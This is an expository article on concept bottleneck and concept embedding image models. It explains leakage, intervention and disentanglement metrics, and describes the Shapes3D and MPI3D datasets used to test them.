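# Shapes3D, MPI3D, CUB and AwA2 as Tests of Concept-Based Image Models

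## Concepts, nuisance factors and the models being tested

A concept-based image model is a neural network that works in two stages. It first predicts named properties of a picture, such as "red" or "curved beak", and then classifies the picture from those predictions. A user can read the predictions to see why the model chose a class, and can overwrite one that looks wrong. Both uses assume that the number labelled "red" represents redness. Researchers test this assumption on datasets that label the properties as well as the class. Four widely used ones are Shapes3D, MPI3D, CUB and AwA2. Shapes3D contains rendered scenes in every combination of the labelled properties, and MPI3D contains a similarly complete set of images recorded with a real robot arm. CUB contains photographs of birds whose attributes were marked by crowd workers, and AwA2 contains photographs of mammals with one attribute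 list for each animal class.

### One picture, sorted

A picture in Shapes3D might show a small red cube on a purple floor. The program that drew it set six properties: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. Properties that a dataset's makers set in this way are called generative factors. An experimenter then gives each factor a role. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) had the model predict the shape, so "cube" is the task label, *y*. "Red" and "small" are concepts, *c*, which are properties with human names that the model receives labels for during training. The floor colour, wall colour and orientation also vary from picture to picture, but they are nuisance factors, *n*, because the model gets no labels for them.

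In the set-up of Almudévar and colleagues, redness is a concept and the purple floor is a nuisance only because somebody labelled the redness and not the floor colour.

Some nuisance factors help determine the task label, so Almudévar and colleagues divide them into two groups. They write $n_y$ for the factors that, together with the concepts, determine the label, and $n_{\bar y}$ for those with no bearing on it. In the original Shapes3D, every colour occurs with every shape, so floor colour does not help predict shape. Almudévar and colleagues delete images until object colour, scale, floor colour and wall colour jointly determine the shape. In this version, floor and wall colour belong to $n_y$ and orientation to $n_{\bar y}$. A network trained to name the shape will do better if it encodes floor colour, even though floor colour is not one of the concepts, but it gains nothing from encoding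 orientation.

Photographs vary in more ways than anyone has listed. In two pictures of a sparrow, the light, the pose and the branch are all nuisance factors, whether or not anyone has recorded them.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard model of this kind is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave it its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), though they trace the idea to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals. Ordinary networks, which go straight from pixels to label, soon became more accurate than those early versions. Koh and colleagues revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and add a training penalty to make each unit match its concept.

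The model has two parts. An encoder *g* takes the image *x* and produces *k* numbers, one concept score for each of the *k* concepts. For a yes-or-no concept the raw score, called a logit, can be any real number, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. On the picture of the cube a good encoder might give 0.97 for "red", 0.02 for "blue" and 0.91 for "small". A label predictor *f* takes those *k* numbers and nothing else, and produces the predicted label:

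$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The label predictor has no access to the pixels, hence the name "bottleneck". It is usually a single linear layer, so a person can read how much weight each concept has for each class. The model requires concept labels only during training.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the label predictor learns from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time.
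- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's scores, errors included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network with a narrow layer; a very large λ approximates sequential training.

The choice of training method affects what a concept score means. Under joint training, errors in predicting the task label also update the encoder, which can then shift its "red" score in any direction that helps predict the shape. Sequential training removes that feedback, but the label predictor can still use any information the scores contain beyond the concepts themselves. An independently trained label predictor is trained only on clean concept labels, so it does not learn to use this extra information.

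On CUB, the jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues misidentified the species in 19.9% of test images, compared with about 24% for the other two training schemes and 17.5% for an ordinary network. They attribute the joint model's advantage over the other two schemes to its freedom to modify the concepts. That freedom helps accuracy, but it is also a reason to examine more closely what the modified concepts contain.

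### Intervention

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with a corrected value to see how the label prediction changes. If the encoder gives "red" a probability of 0.1 on a picture of a red cube, a person can set it to 1 and rerun the label predictor. In experiments, the corrections usually come from the dataset's concept labels. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays with a model that uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

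An intervention changes a number inside the model but does not change the patient or object in the image. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's "swelling" score could still make its arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not treat the arthritis.

When the label predictor takes logits as input, no finite value represents "certainly red", because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. For CUB, Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept is present, and to the 5th if it is absent. Almudévar and colleagues object that this rule of thumb has no sound basis in probability. If a score also depends on other things in the image, knowing the concept is not enough to determine what the score should be.

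Interventions can make predictions worse. In the X-ray experiment, one joint model was trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), and feeding it the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate. Koh and colleagues attributed this to scores that had drifted away from the concepts. However, a label predictor trained on imperfect scores may also handle perfect ones badly simply because its training included none, so such a failure doesn't prove that the scores contained something else.

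### Concept embedding models

One number per concept can carry little information, and accuracy suffers when the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Adding a few unlabelled units beside the concept scores restores accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues found in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) that it makes interventions much less effective. Their alternative, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept by a vector. The network computes two vectors per concept from the image, $\hat{c}^+$ for when the concept is present and $\hat{c}^-$ for when it is absent. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability *p* that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the blend $p\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-p)\,\hat{c}^-$. To intervene, a person sets *p* to 1 or 0. Changing *p* from 0.1 to 1, for example, replaces a mostly "absent" blend with $\hat{c}^+$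 alone. The training procedure makes such replacements at random to prepare the label predictor for them.

However, both vectors come from the image, so the "red is present" vector can differ from one red cube to the next, and an intervention does not remove those differences. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see the extra capacity as the merit of the design, but Almudévar and colleagues see it as a defect because a vector can hold more information unrelated to the concept than a single number can.

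### Accuracy, leakage and probes

Almost every paper reports task accuracy and concept accuracy. Task accuracy is how often the model predicts the right task label. Concept accuracy is how well the encoder's outputs match the concept labels, averaged over the concepts. If most concepts are easy, this average can be high even when a few are predicted badly. Concept accuracy also doesn't detect leakage, which is a larger problem.

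Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. Suppose the "red" score is 0.9 for red objects on purple floors and 0.8 for red objects on orange floors. Both values count as "red", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the label predictor can still recover the floor colour from the score.

Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen representation. They can use one to test for a concept in a network trained without concept labels. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on an ordinary network that had been trained on CUB, and the probes got about 9% of the concept labels wrong, against about 3% for the concept scores of a CBM. Researchers can also test whether a probe can predict a nuisance factor from a concept score. If it can, that is evidence of leakage, but not evidence that the label predictor uses the leaked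 information. A failed probe shows even less, because a stronger classifier might have succeeded.

### Measuring leakage in bits

To say how much has leaked, one needs two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a factor *N* whose values *n* occur with probabilities *p(n)*, it is

$$H(N) = -\sum_n p(n)\,\log_2 p(n)$$

and the unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, $H(N \mid C)$, is the average uncertainty about *N* that remains once *C* is known. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty when one learns the representation *Z* as well:

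$$I(N;Z \mid C) = H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)$$

Here is a made-up dataset with four equally common kinds of picture, and the "red" scores that two imaginary models give them.

| Object colour (concept) | Floor colour (nuisance) | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | purple | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| red | orange | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| blue | green | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| blue | grey | 0.1 | 0.1 |

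With no information about a picture, the floor is equally likely to be any of four colours, so $H(N) = 2$ bits. If the object is red, the floor must be purple or orange, and if it is blue, the floor must be green or grey, so $H(N \mid C) = 1$ bit. Model A's score then identifies the floor colour. For a red object, 0.9 means purple and 0.8 means orange. This leaves no uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Model B's score adds no information about the floor beyond the object's colour, so its conditional mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Both models have a concept accuracy of 100%. A score that pointed to the correct one of the two remaining floor colours three times out of four would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty and so leak 0.19 bits.

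The condition on *C* excludes information that any faithful report of redness would give, which it would be unfair to call leakage. Even model B's score cuts the uncertainty about the floor from two bits to one, because red objects in this dataset stand only on purple or orange floors.

A trained network's scores can take infinitely many values, so nobody can fill in such a table for it. Almudévar and colleagues instead estimate the quantity with two probes. One predicts the nuisance factor from the true concepts alone, and the other predicts it from the concepts and the representation together. Each probe's average log-loss (its penalty for giving low probability to the right answer) serves as an estimate of one of the two entropies. On fresh data, a probe's expected loss can exceed the true entropy but cannot fall below it, so a poor second probe makes a leaky model look less leaky than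 it is.

### Two questions behind "was the concept recovered?"

We can test whether a representation contains the concept and whether it contains anything else. Model A's representation contains the concept but also other information, which concept accuracy does not detect.

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the problem comes from how a CBM is trained. The training loss penalizes a unit if the concept cannot be read from it, but no term penalizes a unit for holding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire image without penalty, so they deny that there was ever a bottleneck. This seems right to me about the training objective, but it does not establish how much a trained network leaks. A linear layer can make only limited use of extra information encoded in a single number, and the amount of leakage has to be measured.

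(Correction to the paragraph above: the garbled sentence should read "As a point about the training objective this is right, but it does not settle how much a trained network actually leaks.")

How strongly training encourages leakage depends on the list of concepts. If the concepts fully determine the task label, the label predictor needs no other information. Otherwise, joint training rewards the encoder for including the missing information in the concept scores, so the "red" score also encodes whether the floor is purple. Training does not reward the encoder for including orientation, but it does not remove it either.

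Correlations in the test images can distort a measure of containment. If every red object stood on a purple floor, and no other object did, a detector of purple floors would score perfectly on "red". Koh and colleagues concede that a skewed test set can inflate a model's score in this way. Such a detector lacks grounding, meaning that its output does not depend on the visual evidence a person would use. A complete grid exposes the problem because it also contains red objects on green floors. Researchers cannot arrange the birds in a photograph collection to cover every combination in this way.

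### A growing field and its test sets

These questions now apply to many models. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of CBM research, covers two papers from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. These are only the papers selected for the survey, so the counts show the direction of growth better than the size of the field. More than 80% of the papers use only images. Knab and colleagues also found no standard procedure for checking leakage or grounding. They describe CUB as widely used but criticize its biased annotations and limited complexity.

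Even so, CUB is still widely used. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) calls it the principal benchmark for CBMs. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses it because earlier papers did, and adds AwA2 and aPY, a smaller dataset of everyday objects and animals. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests on CUB and on versions of CUB and AwA2 with most of the concepts removed. Removing them creates the shortage of information that encourages leakage.

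Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage on five datasets, but only the two grids, Shapes3D and MPI3D, let them identify a nuisance factor unrelated to the task label. On these two, they could test whether a model retains information it doesn't need for the task.

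## Shapes3D: a complete grid of rendered scenes

Each image in Shapes3D shows a single object in a plain room with a coloured floor and wall. In *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), Kim and Mnih used the dataset to test whether a network can discover the factors behind a scene without labels. Researchers working on concept-based models later adopted the dataset and some of the scores its first users had developed.

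### The six factors

Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, released the images, which they rendered at 64 by 64 pixels in an environment built on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The six factors take these values:

| Factor | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Floor colour | 10 | evenly spaced hues |
| Wall colour | 10 | evenly spaced hues |
| Object colour | 10 | evenly spaced hues |
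| Scale | 8 | evenly spaced from 0 to 1 |
| Shape | 4 | cube, cylinder, sphere, pill |
| Orientation | 15 | evenly spaced from −30 to 30 |

The dataset contains every combination exactly once, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 × 8 × 4 × 15 = 480,000 images. The file lists them in a fixed order, with orientation changing fastest, then shape, and so on. A researcher can therefore take a picture of a small red cube on a purple floor and look up the same scene with a green floor, and a good "red" score should be the same for both images.

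### What a full grid guarantees

The labels are exact because they are the settings that produced the image. The list of factors is also complete. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, class Shapes3D among the datasets in which the factors fully determine the image, so two images with the same six values would be identical.

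The factors are also statistically independent. Of the 48,000 images with a red object, 4,800 have a purple floor, which is one in ten, the same share as in the whole dataset. Knowing the object's colour therefore doesn't help predict the floor colour, whose entropy stays at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a probe can predict the floor colour from a "red" score better than chance, the score leaks information about the floor, and a correlation in the data can't be the cause. In a large random sample of the grid, the factors are still approximately independent. A filtered grid, such as the one Almudévar and colleagues made by deleting images, loses this independence so that the task label can depend on chosen factors.

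The labels record the renderer's settings exactly, but those settings are not quite the same as human concepts. One later study translated the eight scales into words ranging from "miniscule" to "enormous", with "slightly big" between "medium size" and "big". A person looking at a single picture might easily choose the neighbouring word. Kim and Mnih also acknowledged that assuming independent factors is a simplification, since it leaves out correlations and hierarchies, and that the assumption suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

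### The first results

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE is a type of variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code. FactorVAE adds a penalty for statistical dependence between the numbers, to encourage each number to represent one factor.

To score the result, Kim and Mnih held one factor fixed, varied the others at random, and noted which number in the code varied least relative to its usual spread. In a disentangled code, the same number varies least every time a given factor is fixed. A full grid contains all the images this procedure needs, but Kim and Mnih point out that a dataset with missing combinations may not.

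On Shapes3D, the best runs of FactorVAE and an older method, β-VAE, both scored a perfect 1.00. But across many random seeds, both methods had difficulty separating shape from scale, so independent factors in the dataset evidently do not guarantee separate units in the network.

### DCI, worked through

A more common score today is DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). DCI stands for the three quantities they define, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Papers on concept models mostly report disentanglement.

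The calculation uses a frozen representation and the true factor values. For each factor, one trains a predictor, such as a random forest, on all the units of the representation, then measures how much the predictor uses each unit. This gives an importance matrix *R*, in which $R_{ij}$ is the importance of unit *i* for predicting factor *j*. Here is an invented example with three units and three factors.

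| | Floor colour | Shape | Scale | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Unit 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives a set of proportions $P_{ij}$ for each unit. The unit's score is one minus the entropy of those proportions, with logarithms to base *K*, the number of factors:

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

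Unit 1 has proportions (1, 0, 0). Their entropy is 0, so $D_1 = 1$. Unit 2 has (0, ½, ½), with entropy log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63, so $D_2 ≈ 0.37$. Unit 3 has (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the largest possible entropy, so $D_3 = 0$.

The overall score weights each unit by its share of the total importance, so that a unit with no information about any factor hardly counts:

$$D = \frac{0.7}{3}(1) + \frac{1.4}{3}(0.37) + \frac{0.9}{3}(0) \approx 0.41$$

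Completeness is the same calculation applied to the columns, and it measures whether one unit is enough for each factor. In the example, each factor gets 70% of its importance from one unit and 30% from another, so completeness is 0.44. Informativeness is the error of the predictors.

The disentanglement score does not measure whether a concept model's units match their names. If a CBM's "red" unit detected small objects and its "small" unit detected red ones, the score could still be perfect, so one has to check concept accuracy as well. The score also covers only the factors in the matrix, so it won't show that a unit encodes orientation if orientation has no column.

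Leakage is harder to detect with DCI when the leaked information is redundant. Suppose the floor unit identifies the floor colour perfectly and the "red" unit also contains a little information about it. A random forest that predicts floor colour gains little accuracy from the "red" unit, so that unit gets almost no importance. DCI can therefore be close to 1 for a model that leaks.

The choice of predictor also affects the score. On images of a coloured teapot, Eastwood and Williams gave the same β-VAE code a disentanglement score of 0.66 with a linear predictor and 0.90 with a random forest. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same kind of predictor.

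### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG) needs no trained predictor. For each factor, it is computed by measuring the mutual information between the factor and every unit, subtracting the second-highest value from the highest, and dividing the result by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. Shape in Shapes3D has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the best unit has 1.6 bits of mutual information with shape and the second-best has 0.4, the gap for shape is (1.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

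A low MIG means that several units share a factor. MIG does not directly penalise a unit for encoding several factors, whereas DCI's disentanglement score measures how far each unit is limited to one. Locatello and colleagues still found the two scores strongly correlated across their trained models. They computed MIG by sorting each unit's values into 20 bins, so MIG too depends on arbitrary settings.

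### Why images alone cannot identify the factors

All these scores use the true factor values, but the autoencoders learn from images only. Locatello and colleagues proved that images alone are not enough to learn to separate the factors without further assumptions.

Take two factors, $z_1$ for floor colour and $z_2$ for object size, and draw each independently from a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

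$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the pairs is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables are also independent and standard normal, so two different programs could produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. Program A draws $z_1$ and $z_2$ at random and renders the scene. Program B draws $u_1$ and $u_2$ at random, converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$, and renders the scene in the same way. In program B, a change in $u_1$ alters both the floor colour and the object size. A network that recovers $z_1$ and $z_2$ is therefore perfectly disentangled if program A made the pictures and thoroughly entangled if program B did, and no one can tell from the pictures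 which program made them.

The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. The proof stretches each factor separately until it has a normal distribution, applies a rotation that mixes all the factors, and then undoes the stretching. The new variables have the same distribution as the original factors, but each one depends on all of the originals. Infinitely many rotations do this. Eastwood and Williams had noted a linear version of the problem, which had long been known in factor analysis.

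Shapes3D has discrete factors, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but a similar construction works. If the floor colours *f* and the wall colours *w* are numbered from 0 to 9, the pair (*f* + *w*, *f* + 2*w*) modulo 10 takes each of its 100 values equally often and identifies both colours, just as (*f*, *w*) does. This is an unnatural way to describe a room, but the frequencies of the images do not rule it out.

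A preference for simpler descriptions rules it out. A network may have such a preference, called an inductive bias, because of its architecture or training. Locatello and colleagues say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice if the bias suits the data, but they argue that the bias is necessary and that authors should state what it is.

### What concept labels settle

If each picture is labelled with its value of $z_1$, a network that outputs $u_1$ makes errors, and training corrects them, so the labels determine which axis the network learns. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier would succeed with unlimited labelled data, while no method is guaranteed to succeed with unlimited unlabelled data. The theorem is therefore not an objection to CBMs, which receive labels for their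 concepts.

It does apply to unlabelled factors. If $z_1$ has labels and two other factors do not, rotating those two changes neither the images nor the labels, so the labels for $z_1$ do not help the network separate them. This matters for models that place unlabelled units next to the concept scores.

Labels do not prevent leakage either. The imaginary model A's "red" scores agreed with every label, yet the floor colour could still be inferred from them. The theorem also does not establish how many labels a network needs or how accurate they must be, so those questions have to be answered by experiments.

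### How unsupervised methods fared in 2018

Locatello and colleagues also compared 12,600 models. They trained six kinds of VAE at six settings each, with 50 random seeds, on seven datasets including Shapes3D. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

On average, the method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

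This would matter less if one could recognise the lucky runs without labels. The researchers tried to do so using quantities such as the error in reconstructing the image, but found no clear pattern on Shapes3D or elsewhere. They also tried choosing settings on one dataset and using them on another. When they used the same score on both, the transferred settings did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials, not far above 50%. So even methods that trained without labels needed them in practice to pick out the good models.

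They also found no reliable evidence that disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They advised caution about that result, since few of their models were well disentangled.

### An early comparison with concept models

In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared CBMs with VAEs weakly supervised with pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. They used Shapes3D and dSprites, a similar grid of flat white shapes. For most experiments, they reduced Shapes3D to 14,000 images by keeping every shape but only roughly every second value of each remaining factor.

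Both methods needed labels for almost 40% of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60%, although CBMs made better use of their labels. That is a poor result for a dataset with six factors and no clutter. This result comes from 2021 models trained on a small grid, so it doesn't establish how many labels concepts require in general.

Their other experiments are more instructive today. One tested a method that learns to read concepts from the hidden layers of a network already trained on the task, using only 500 labelled images. The experiment used three tasks. In the easiest, the network had to name the shape. In the next, it only had to say which of two groups the shape belonged to. In the last, the label was true when the object belonged to a given shape group or a given size group, but not both (an exclusive-or). The method did well on all three tasks, but its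 accuracy on the concepts fell as the label depended less on their exact values. A network trained to tell two groups of shapes apart can discard the differences within each group, and the method cannot then recover them.

Kazhdan and colleagues also found that the VAEs neglected "quiet" concepts, which change few pixels or change them only slightly. An autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the image, so it first learns the factors that change the pixels most. In a coloured version of dSprites, the choice of the two colours strongly affected how well the models learned the colour concept. CBMs were much less affected by such differences, because their training loss refers to the concepts directly. A full grid makes every value of a factor equally frequent, but a change in the size of a small object is still less visible than a change in the colour of a wall.

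### Replacing exact labels with a model's guesses

Outside synthetic datasets, concept labels cost money, and many recent CBMs get them from a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images together with text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the concepts.

They turned Shapes3D into 42 yes-or-no concepts, leaving out orientation: ten colours each for the floor, wall and object, eight sizes and four shapes. The task was to predict whether an image contains a red pill, which is true of one in 40 images in the full grid. They ran parallel tests on CUB and CelebA. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models predicted gender from the 39 other attributes.

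The VLMs were surprisingly bad at labelling Shapes3D. Precision is the share of "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that receive a "yes". CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a description, had 0.18 and 0.64, but on CUB it reached 0.97 and 0.90. LLaVA, which answers questions about images, scored 0.13 on both measures for Shapes3D. Debole and colleagues suspect that the Shapes3D results are poor because the rendered scenes look too different from the VLMs' training images, not because the VLMs can't recognise colours and shapes.

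LLaVA's prompt gave the image's class before the question about a concept, so on CUB the model could have answered partly from text about the species in its training data. The models tested were also small even for early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about what today's VLMs could do.

The researchers then compared an ordinary CBM, trained on the datasets' own labels, with four models trained on VLM output. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, and a simple baseline called Naïve uses LLaVA's answers. In the table, label F1 combines precision and recall on the task. Higher is better in every column except leakage.

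| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
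| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Debole and colleagues describe the concept AUC column as the area under the ROC curve, but the values look more like areas under a precision-recall curve. ROC AUC measures how reliably a score ranks images with a concept above images without it. Random scores would average 0.5, so a value of 0.17 would mean that the model usually ranks images without the concept higher. Under a precision-recall curve, chance performance equals the frequency of the concept, which averages 5 in 42, or 0.12, on Shapes3D. The CBM trained on exact labels is far ahead on either reading.

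On Shapes3D, LF-CBM finds red pills almost as well as the CBM does, with an F1 of 0.96, although its concept scores bear little relation to the concepts they are named after. Someone who looked only at task performance would think that both models had learned the concepts.

The leakage score helps to explain how this is possible. It differs from the measure in bits described earlier, because it concerns information about the task label and not about a nuisance factor. Debole and colleagues rank the *k* concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts, one using the model's scores and the other using the true concept values. If the model's scores do better, they must contain something that the true concepts do not. The leakage score averages this advantage over all ℓ, counting negative gaps as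 zero:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\!\left(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\,0\right)$$

The constant *Z* scales the maximum to 1. On a full grid, the true floor and wall colours carry no information about red pills, so a classifier that finds red pills from "floor colour" scores must be using other information in those scores. LF-CBM gets 0.64 and LaBo 0.81.

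A low leakage score does not always indicate a good model. VLG-CBM has the lowest score on Shapes3D, at 0.06, but it can barely do the task and so has little information to leak. On CUB, the true attributes are enough to identify the species, so it is hard to improve on them, and LF-CBM scores 0.01 despite its poor concepts.

The prompt may explain Naïve's 0.99 on CelebA. If it named the person's gender before asking about lipstick or a moustache, the answers could carry information about gender into the concept labels. Debole and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and they did not test it by running a version without the class name.

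DCI follows the concept AUC closely in all three datasets, but leakage does not. Even the CBM trained on exact labels, with a DCI of 0.99 on Shapes3D, has a leakage score of 0.18. The redundancy problem described above could explain this, because when each concept has a unit that predicts it very well, the importance matrix looks clean even if other units hold traces of the same information.

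## MPI3D: a grid recorded with a real robot arm

Shapes3D has exact labels and every combination of factors, but its images are all rendered. MPI3D applies the same design to photographs of physical objects. Gondal and colleagues introduced it in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), along with two simulated copies of the same scenes. Until then, researchers had tested disentanglement methods systematically only on synthetic images, so nobody knew how well they would work on photographs.

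### The platform and the seven factors

Each picture shows a robot arm in the centre of a closed cage, holding one 3D-printed object at its tip. The experimenters can swap this object for another. Black sheets cover the cage to keep out stray light, and three lamps inside light it fairly evenly. Three cameras record the scene from different heights. A turntable at the bottom forms the background, and Gondal and colleagues turned it so that only one of its colours was visible at a time.

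The arm has two joints, one rotating around a vertical axis at the base and the other around a horizontal axis. Each covers 180 degrees in 40 equal steps of about 4.5 degrees.

| Factor | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | 6 | red, green, blue, white, olive, brown |
| Object shape | 6 | cylinder, hexagonal prism, cube, sphere, square-based pyramid, cone |
| Object size | 2 | about 65 mm and 45 mm across |
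| Camera height | 3 | one per camera |
| Background colour | 3 | sea green, salmon, purple |
| First arm joint | 40 | equal steps over 180 degrees |
| Second arm joint | 40 | equal steps over 180 degrees |

The dataset contains every combination of factor values once, which makes 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images. The factors are therefore independent, as in Shapes3D. The paper mentions four shapes but lists six, and only six gives the stated total.

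Each combination of the other five factors appears in 1,600 pictures, one for each pair of joint positions, so many pictures differ from their neighbours only by a movement of a few degrees. If a researcher splits the images at random into training and test sets, almost every test image has a near-copy in the training set, and a high test score is weak evidence that a model can handle new scenes. Holding out whole combinations of factors is a harder test.

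The six factors in Shapes3D fully determine each image, but the seven in MPI3D do not quite determine a photograph, because lenses distort colours slightly and real surfaces reflect light in complicated ways. The objects may also differ in unrecorded ways. Each of the 72 combinations of colour, shape and size appears in 14,400 pictures. If the large red cube had a scratch, it could be visible in thousands of them, and a network could learn to recognise the cube by the scratch. The closed cage keeps such unlisted nuisance factors small but does not remove them.

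### Four versions under one name

Both simulated versions have the same seven factors as the photographs. Gondal and colleagues made the realistic version from the design files they had used to build the platform and print the objects, then adjusted the surface materials and camera positions by hand until the renderings matched reference photographs. The renderings are hard to tell from the real images, although some details, such as a crack in the floor, appear only in the photographs. The toy version is deliberately simplified.

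A later, fourth version uses the same platform and real cameras, but the arm holds a coffee cup, a tennis ball, a croissant or a beer cup, according to its Hugging Face page. With four shapes and four colours, the grid shrinks to 460,800 images.

| Version | Source of the images | Resolution | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D-toy | simplified rendering | 64 × 64 | 1,036,800 |
| MPI3D-realistic | detailed rendering | 256 × 256 | 1,036,800 |
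| MPI3D-real | photographs of printed shapes | 512 × 512 | 1,036,800 |
| MPI3D-complex | photographs of everyday objects | 64 × 64 as distributed | 460,800 |

Most experiments shrink all the images to 64 by 64 pixels, so the higher resolutions in the table rarely matter in practice.

Later papers do not always specify which version they used. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes MPI3D as "rendered in controlled 3D scenes", which fits only the two simulated versions, but does not specify which one. The number of images it gives does not identify the version either, because three versions have the same number. *L-VAE* (2025) uses the version with everyday objects but then calls it just "MPI3D". *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) lists results for "MPI3D-C", where the C probably stands for "complex".

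*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) does specify that it uses the toy version of MPI3D. In its experiment, the model encodes two pictures, replaces one factor in the first code with the corresponding factor from the second, and generates a new picture from the result. In the examples shown, only the chosen property changes. This is encouraging, but the pictures are simplified renderings, and a reader who saw only the name "MPI3D" might think they were photographs.

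### The first test of transfer

Gondal and colleagues trained the six kinds of VAE that Locatello and colleagues had compared. They used five settings per method, three random seeds and three datasets (toy, realistic and real), which makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 models. Each model compressed images of 64 by 64 pixels into ten numbers per image.

The models reconstructed the toy images best and the photographs worst. Their disentanglement scores varied so much between settings and seeds that the study could not determine which method was best. But every method scored much better when trained and tested on the same version of the images than when trained on simulated images and tested on photographs.

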